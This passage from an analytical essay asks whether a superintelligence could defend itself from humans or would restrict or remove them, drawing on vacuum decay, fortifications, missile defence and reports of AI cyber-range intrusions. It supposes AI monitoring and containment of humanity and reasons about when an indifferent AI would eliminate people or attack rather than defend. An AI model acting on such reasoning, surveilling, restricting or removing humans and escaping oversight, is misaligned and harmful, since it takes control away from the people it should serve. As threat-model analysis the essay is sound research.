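Stone has since partly changed his mind. In the original essay he wrote that attack would always win in the end, though he admitted that most people he had talked to disagreed. In a sequel, he says that basic physics probably gives spacefaring civilisations an advantage in defence. He still worries about disasters that have no defence, and his estimate of the chance that at least one of them is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies between 20% and 70% depending on the day.

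One reader of Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that a civilisation with even one Dyson sphere would be almost impossible to wipe out unless present physics were badly wrong. The reader called the danger a small risk that had been overlooked. That seems closer to the evidence than the title's "probably doom", though vacuum decay doesn't require present physics to be badly wrong, since the Standard Model itself predicts that the vacuum is metastable.

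A more practical answer is to send AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from building such weapons. Finnveden expects people to have very capable AIs, and plenty of time to plan, before they settle other stars. A commenter on Stone's essay argued that a superintelligence would already govern everything by then. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before superintelligence arrives, but conceded that a later, faster mission could probably catch up with it.

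If monitors work, the calculation that gave 63% no longer applies, because the star systems aren't free to take the risk. To keep the total risk from 100,000 systems below 1% over a billion years, monitors would have to hold each system's chance of causing a disaster below about 10⁻¹⁴ per century. Stone thinks a government able to prevent every such disaster would have to be nearly all-knowing and all-powerful. In the sequel he suggests limiting the resources each civilisation may own, so that none can acquire the necessary equipment, and letting only an enforcer hold more.

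### Getting out of reach

Distance gives some protection even from vacuum decay, because the expansion of space would keep a bubble that started on Earth today from ever travelling further than about 16 billion light years. *Destroying the universe* uses this to model how many settled galaxies would survive if many of them triggered decay. The bubbles could never catch settlers who moved outwards at the speed of light, so galaxies on the frontier would tend to survive. If settlers move at that speed and an average of *n* galaxies in the reachable region trigger decay as soon as settlers arrive, roughly 12/*n* of the settled galaxies survive when *n* is large. With 1,000 triggers, that is about 1.2%.

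A superintelligence that wanted to escape a bubble started by humans would need fast probes and a long head start. Suppose its probes travel outwards at a constant 99% of the speed of light. They can eventually settle space out to about 99% of the 16-billion-light-year limit. If humans trigger decay *T* years after the probes leave, the bubble stops about *T* light years short of the same limit. Some settlements escape only if *T* is more than 1% of 16 billion, or 160 million years. Probes travelling at 99.99% of the speed of light would reduce this to 1.6 million years.

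Even then, the bubble would destroy nearly everything the superintelligence had. At either speed, the superintelligence would have to delay humans by more than three billion years to save half of its territory by volume. Getting out of reach is therefore a poor substitute for stopping humans from acquiring the weapon.

### Humans would have to obtain the weapon first

People would have to design, build and use any of these weapons before a superintelligence stopped them. It could watch the planet closely and would probably understand the relevant physics long before they did. If it found that vacuum decay was impossible to trigger, it could ignore that danger. Otherwise, it would know what equipment to look for.

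| Weapon | What humans would need | What a watching AI might notice | Defence after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | One working factory and some unguarded material | Heat from growing factories | Destroy them while they are few |
| Strange matter | A way to compress matter beyond the density of an atomic nucleus | The machinery and its energy supply | Possibly repel it, if it spreads at all |
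| Vacuum decay | A vast accelerator, microscopic black holes or some unknown method | An accelerator millions of kilometres long, but perhaps not an unknown method | None, except being out of reach |

Of the three, self-replicating machines are the easiest to imagine humans building in secret, but also the easiest to fight. Vacuum decay would be the hardest to stop, but it is also the hardest to imagine humans preparing in secret. An undiscovered way to trigger it in a laboratory would be the worst case for the shield reply, but humans would have to find that method before the superintelligence did.

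Anyone who triggered vacuum decay would also die. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering across a whole galaxy. Humans under the control of a superintelligence might instead want the weapon so they could threaten it into giving up power. This threat could be very effective because the superintelligence would stand to lose everything. It would therefore have a strong reason to prevent humans from ever being able to make the threat.

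Even a small chance that the weapon is possible would require very reliable containment. If a superintelligence thought there was a 10% chance that humans could trigger decay, it would need to keep their chance of getting the equipment below one in 100 million over the whole future to hold the total risk below one in a billion. The 10⁻⁷ chance per century assumed above for each star system equals 10⁻⁹ a year. At that rate, on the earlier illustrative figures, an indifferent agent would do better to remove humans within weeks. But that rate was assumed for free civilisations that each control a star system, and closely watched people on one planet should be far less dangerous.

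Killing humans would remove only their share of the risk. If a superintelligence settled 100,000 star systems with copies of itself that later came to want different things, each copy would be far better placed than humans to build a weapon that could defeat its defences. The superintelligence would have to monitor its own settlements anyway, and could watch humans with the same system for little extra effort. Monitoring humans would work only if they never acquired the technology that made the other settlements dangerous, so the superintelligence would have to restrict what humans could build for as long as they existed.

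## The record of fortifications, missile defence and computer security

A superintelligence that restricts humans for as long as they exist needs defences that last just as long. People have built many defences they expected to be decisive, and some held for centuries.

### Fortresses and siege cannon

For about a thousand years, the land walls of Constantinople kept out every army that attacked them. In 1453 an Ottoman army with large cannon broke through in less than eight weeks. One failure in a thousand years suggests a yearly risk of very roughly one in a thousand, which is a million times the one-in-a-billion level used in earlier examples. The walls' long success was little help in predicting this failure, because the attackers' weapons had changed.

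Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, points out that cannon could not defeat castles until rulers had governments and economies able to make the guns and keep them supplied. Engineers then redesigned fortresses with low, thick ramparts and projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along the foot of the wall. A Spanish army that besieged Ostend in 1601 needed more than three years to take it.

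Hammes describes similar reversals in later wars. From late in the American Civil War until almost the end of the First World War, rifled guns and trenches made it extremely dangerous to advance over open ground. Light machine guns, mortars, tanks and aircraft then gave the advantage back to attackers. Hammes now expects the advantage to return to defenders, because modern sensors can find anything that moves, while a defender can stay still and hidden until it fires. An early AI in a data centre could stay still, but it couldn't hide from its owners, who would know where the data centre was.

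Some fortifications fail because they leave part of a border uncovered. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border, and in 1940 the German army went round it through Belgium. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reports that cost was a significant reason why France had not extended the line. The paper also observes that a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, since an attacker can concentrate on any gap.

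In 1944 the Allies used deception to keep the Germans guessing about where the invasion would come. The Germans had to spread their forces between several stretches of coast, which left a gap in their defences. The Allies outnumbered the defenders at the Normandy landing sites but still struggled there.

### Missile defence and Nitze's criterion

In 1975 the United States finished a site in North Dakota with about 100 interceptors to protect its nuclear missiles. The House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational. The Soviet Union could put several warheads on each missile, so it could overwhelm the site fairly easily.

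Ten years later President Reagan hoped to build a much larger defence, partly in space. His adviser Paul Nitze proposed two tests for it. The defence had to survive an attack on itself, and countering each additional missile had to cost the defender less than the missile cost the attacker. Otherwise the attacker could keep building missiles until they overwhelmed the defence.

A simple model, which Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the missile defence literature, shows how demanding the second test is. The attacker launches *A* missiles and the defender launches *D* interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance *Q* of hitting the target. The expected number of hits is

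*QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose that *P* is 50% and every surviving missile hits. Against 100 missiles, 400 interceptors let through an average of 6.25. If both sides double their forces, an average of 12.5 get through. To keep the average at 6.25 against 200 missiles, the defender needs 1,000 interceptors, which is 600 more for 100 extra missiles. The defence passes Nitze's test only if six interceptors cost less than one missile. If interceptors work 90% of the time, the defender needs about two for each extra missile.

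The American system against long-range missiles has hit its target in a little over half of about 20 interception tests since 1999. The testers knew roughly when and where the target would appear, which a real defender might not know.

Decoys make the defender's task much harder. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it, and an attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. If each of 100 missiles releases nine convincing decoys along with its warhead, the defender faces 1,000 objects. Sending four interceptors at each object would take 4,000 interceptors, compared with 400 if there were no decoys. Air resistance eventually separates the balloons from the warheads, but by then the warheads are very close to their targets.

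A rich enough defender could still fire many interceptors at each missile, but this helps less if the interceptors tend to fail together. Thirty interceptors that each had an independent 50% chance of success would let a missile through about once in a billion attempts. However, a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other 29.

Nitze's criterion also assumes that the two sides have comparable budgets. A superintelligence with a million times humanity's resources could spend six times as much as its human attackers and use only a tiny fraction of what it has. The criterion is more relevant to a rival superintelligence, which could keep adding missiles.

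### War in Earth orbit

Distance helps defenders in Millidge's war between galaxies, but satellites around the Earth have much less protection. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that orbit favours the attacker. On land, defenders can hide, fortify their positions and fight close to their supplies, while an attacking army tends to weaken as it advances. A satellite is far from its base and has almost nowhere to hide, and an attack in orbit doesn't weaken in the same way. Kleitz concludes that the best defence in space is an immediate, coordinated counterattack. This policy could tempt each side to strike first, though Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control can reduce that danger.

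Hammes reaches the opposite conclusion, that attackers no longer have the advantage against satellites. They used to have it because weapons were cheaper than the few large satellites they could destroy, and replacing a satellite took months or years. Now operators can divide the same work among many small satellites and launch replacements quickly. Hammes makes an exception for GPS, because banks, telephone networks and many other services depend on its time signal and have no ready substitute.

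The two arguments are partly about different things. Kleitz explains why any particular satellite is hard to protect, while Hammes explains how a service can survive the loss of many satellites. An AI with copies in orbit could also survive the loss of many of them if any copy could take over from any other, but it would depend on a single target that is hard to protect if they all relied on one power station or control centre.

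### Does the balance ever really change?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok claims that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed much, even during technological revolutions. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. American military spending on computer security rose by only about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no visible increase in biological attacks. His longest data series, deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013, shows almost no long-run trend.

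Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because everyone has to do both. An invader must hold what it has conquered, and hackers need to protect their own computers. Defenders also adapt. When accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from a distance, bodyguards bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers.

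The logarithmic scale on the graph of war deaths makes the yearly rate look steadier than it is. The rate varies between about one and 100 deaths per 100,000 people. Death rates also don't show whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The First World War is a peak on the graph even though defenders had a great advantage, because armies kept attacking. The evidence from computer security has a similar weakness, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. Cheap, strong encryption was a large gain for defenders, and much of today's online trade would not exist without it.

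*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* proposes looking at territory instead of deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30% of the world's land. The four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled far less than 1%, so over the long run conquest seems to have been worthwhile. The essay also notes that the worst wars have become deadlier, since wars that killed more than 100 per 100,000 people worldwide were unknown before 1600 and have since happened several times a century. A reader replied that this may only mean that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but barely affected the global figure.

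The essay also argues that a temporary advantage is enough to conquer somebody permanently, even if the balance later recovers. It adds that an AI may not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it no longer relied on human labour, it could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself. Tabarrok expects stability mainly because attackers must also defend themselves against the same weapons, and that reason would not apply to such an AI.

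If Tabarrok is right that the balance between offence and defence never moves far, an almost perfect shield is unlikely, as is a decisive weapon. His argument therefore also weakens the shield reply.

A more basic objection, from 2026, is that there is no single balance to measure. An attacker that needs three times the defender's spending to seize half a country might need only equal spending to seize all of it, if the defender can't cover the whole territory. The balance also depends on who attacks. Suppose humans would have to spend three times as much as an AI to break its shield, while the AI could overcome human defences with a sixth of what humans spend on them. Multiplying the two ratios gives

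3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

A result below one means attacking is the better use of resources overall. The AI's advantage is threefold in defence and sixfold in attack, so it may prefer to attack even though its shield takes few resources.

Strengthening one defence can weaken another. A country that seals its borders against invasion may make a biological attack more attractive to a neighbour, because the sealed border would stop the disease from spreading back. Similarly, an AI that cut its data centres off from the network would be harder to hack but might be slower to notice a secret rival project.

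### Why investment may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. Their main example is a race to find flaws in software. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is called a zero-day, because the defender has had no days to fix it. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the defender's software. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can expect to hold

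min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the fraction that the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Fraction the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
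| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. When armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops at a weak point, but a large enough defending army can hold the entire front.

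This pattern appears if four conditions are met. A fully defended point holds, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker finds gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall around a target. More investment on both sides would then keep helping the attacker, as it does in the missile calculation above. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate.

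The software model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New flaws help the attacker, and programmers add them with every update. Defenders therefore win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Even then, a defender who finds 99 of 100 flaws may not be safe, because a capable attacker may need only the one that remains. Verified software, like the seL4 kernel described earlier, avoids this problem by ruling out whole classes of flaws at once.

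The same formula gives extreme results when the sides are very unequal. If a superintelligence can find all 100 flaws in its own software, human attackers get no zero-days however hard they search. If it attacks software in which human defenders have found only 20 of the 100 flaws, it gets the other 80 as zero-days.

Wars also show that superior ability can outweigh the advantage of defending. Hammes cites Azerbaijan, which used modern weapons and methods against Armenian forces still relying on twentieth-century ones. But these were two human armies with equipment only a few decades apart. Nobody has observed a contest as unequal as one between a superintelligence and humans, let alone one at technological maturity, so history can't show how such a contest would go.

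### AI systems as attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

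AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete another network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, and the models began with access to them.

AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut one other run short. Twelve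 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but failure is clearly no longer the normal result.

The models had to obtain the encrypted form of an administrator's password for the company's research computers. Nobody told them how, so they designed experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

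The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was watching for intruders. Some of Windows's protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, although they still had no passwords. AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in a future version.

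Other conditions probably understated what the models could do. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, which AISI describes as a lower bound. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But it added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

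In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into the computers of real organisations. Together with the AISI tests, these break-ins are strong evidence that current infrastructure is far from provably secure. An early AI running on it would have the same weaknesses, and humans who wanted to attack that AI could use other AI models to look for them.

Those models do not have to come from the leading companies. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far on The Last Ones as a leading Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a less capable Anthropic model that was seven months older. If the gap stays this short, a superintelligence that wanted to contain humans would have to watch far more than a few laboratories.

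### AI systems as defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting flaws help both attackers and defenders, and may shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways. The best measurements so far come from Project Glasswing. Starting in spring 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Chinese and Russian companies couldn't take part.

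Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the two groups using public records of software flaws. Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to those without it. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although the extra discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who had to check and repair them.

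Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra information. Before the project, they exploited about 1.4% of the companies' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies, mainly because fewer of the flaws were already under attack when the companies disclosed them. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

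However, attackers exploited the same number of flaws as before. If a company discloses two and a half times as many flaws and the number exploited stays the same, the exploited share falls by 60% without any reduction in attacks. The result is therefore better evidence that disclosure did no harm than that the companies became safer.

The companies had not run out of flaws to find, either. By June their monthly disclosures had exceeded four times the 2025 average. This rise doesn't show how many flaws remain, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, discoveries grow in proportion to effort until the defender has found every flaw. If the companies have found fewer than half of their flaws, greater effort on both sides could still help attackers.

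Some of the danger may also have moved to companies without access to Mythos Preview. Independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws, and those who had specialised in the companies with access faced competition from the model. They reported 57% fewer flaws in those companies' software and about two and a half times as many in other companies'. This helps the other companies if they fix the flaws, but attackers could likewise look for flaws where the best defensive tools aren't available.

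Repairs can still be slower than attacks. Mosk cites a finding that a flaw already under attack stays unpatched for a median of nine days and an average of 34, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to get through AISI's network. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

A patch also protects a machine only after it is installed, and Mosk's data don't show when users installed the patches. A superintelligence that ran all its own machines could repair every copy of the software almost at once, but one that still depended on human data centres might have to wait for the owners to install the patch, or break in to install it.
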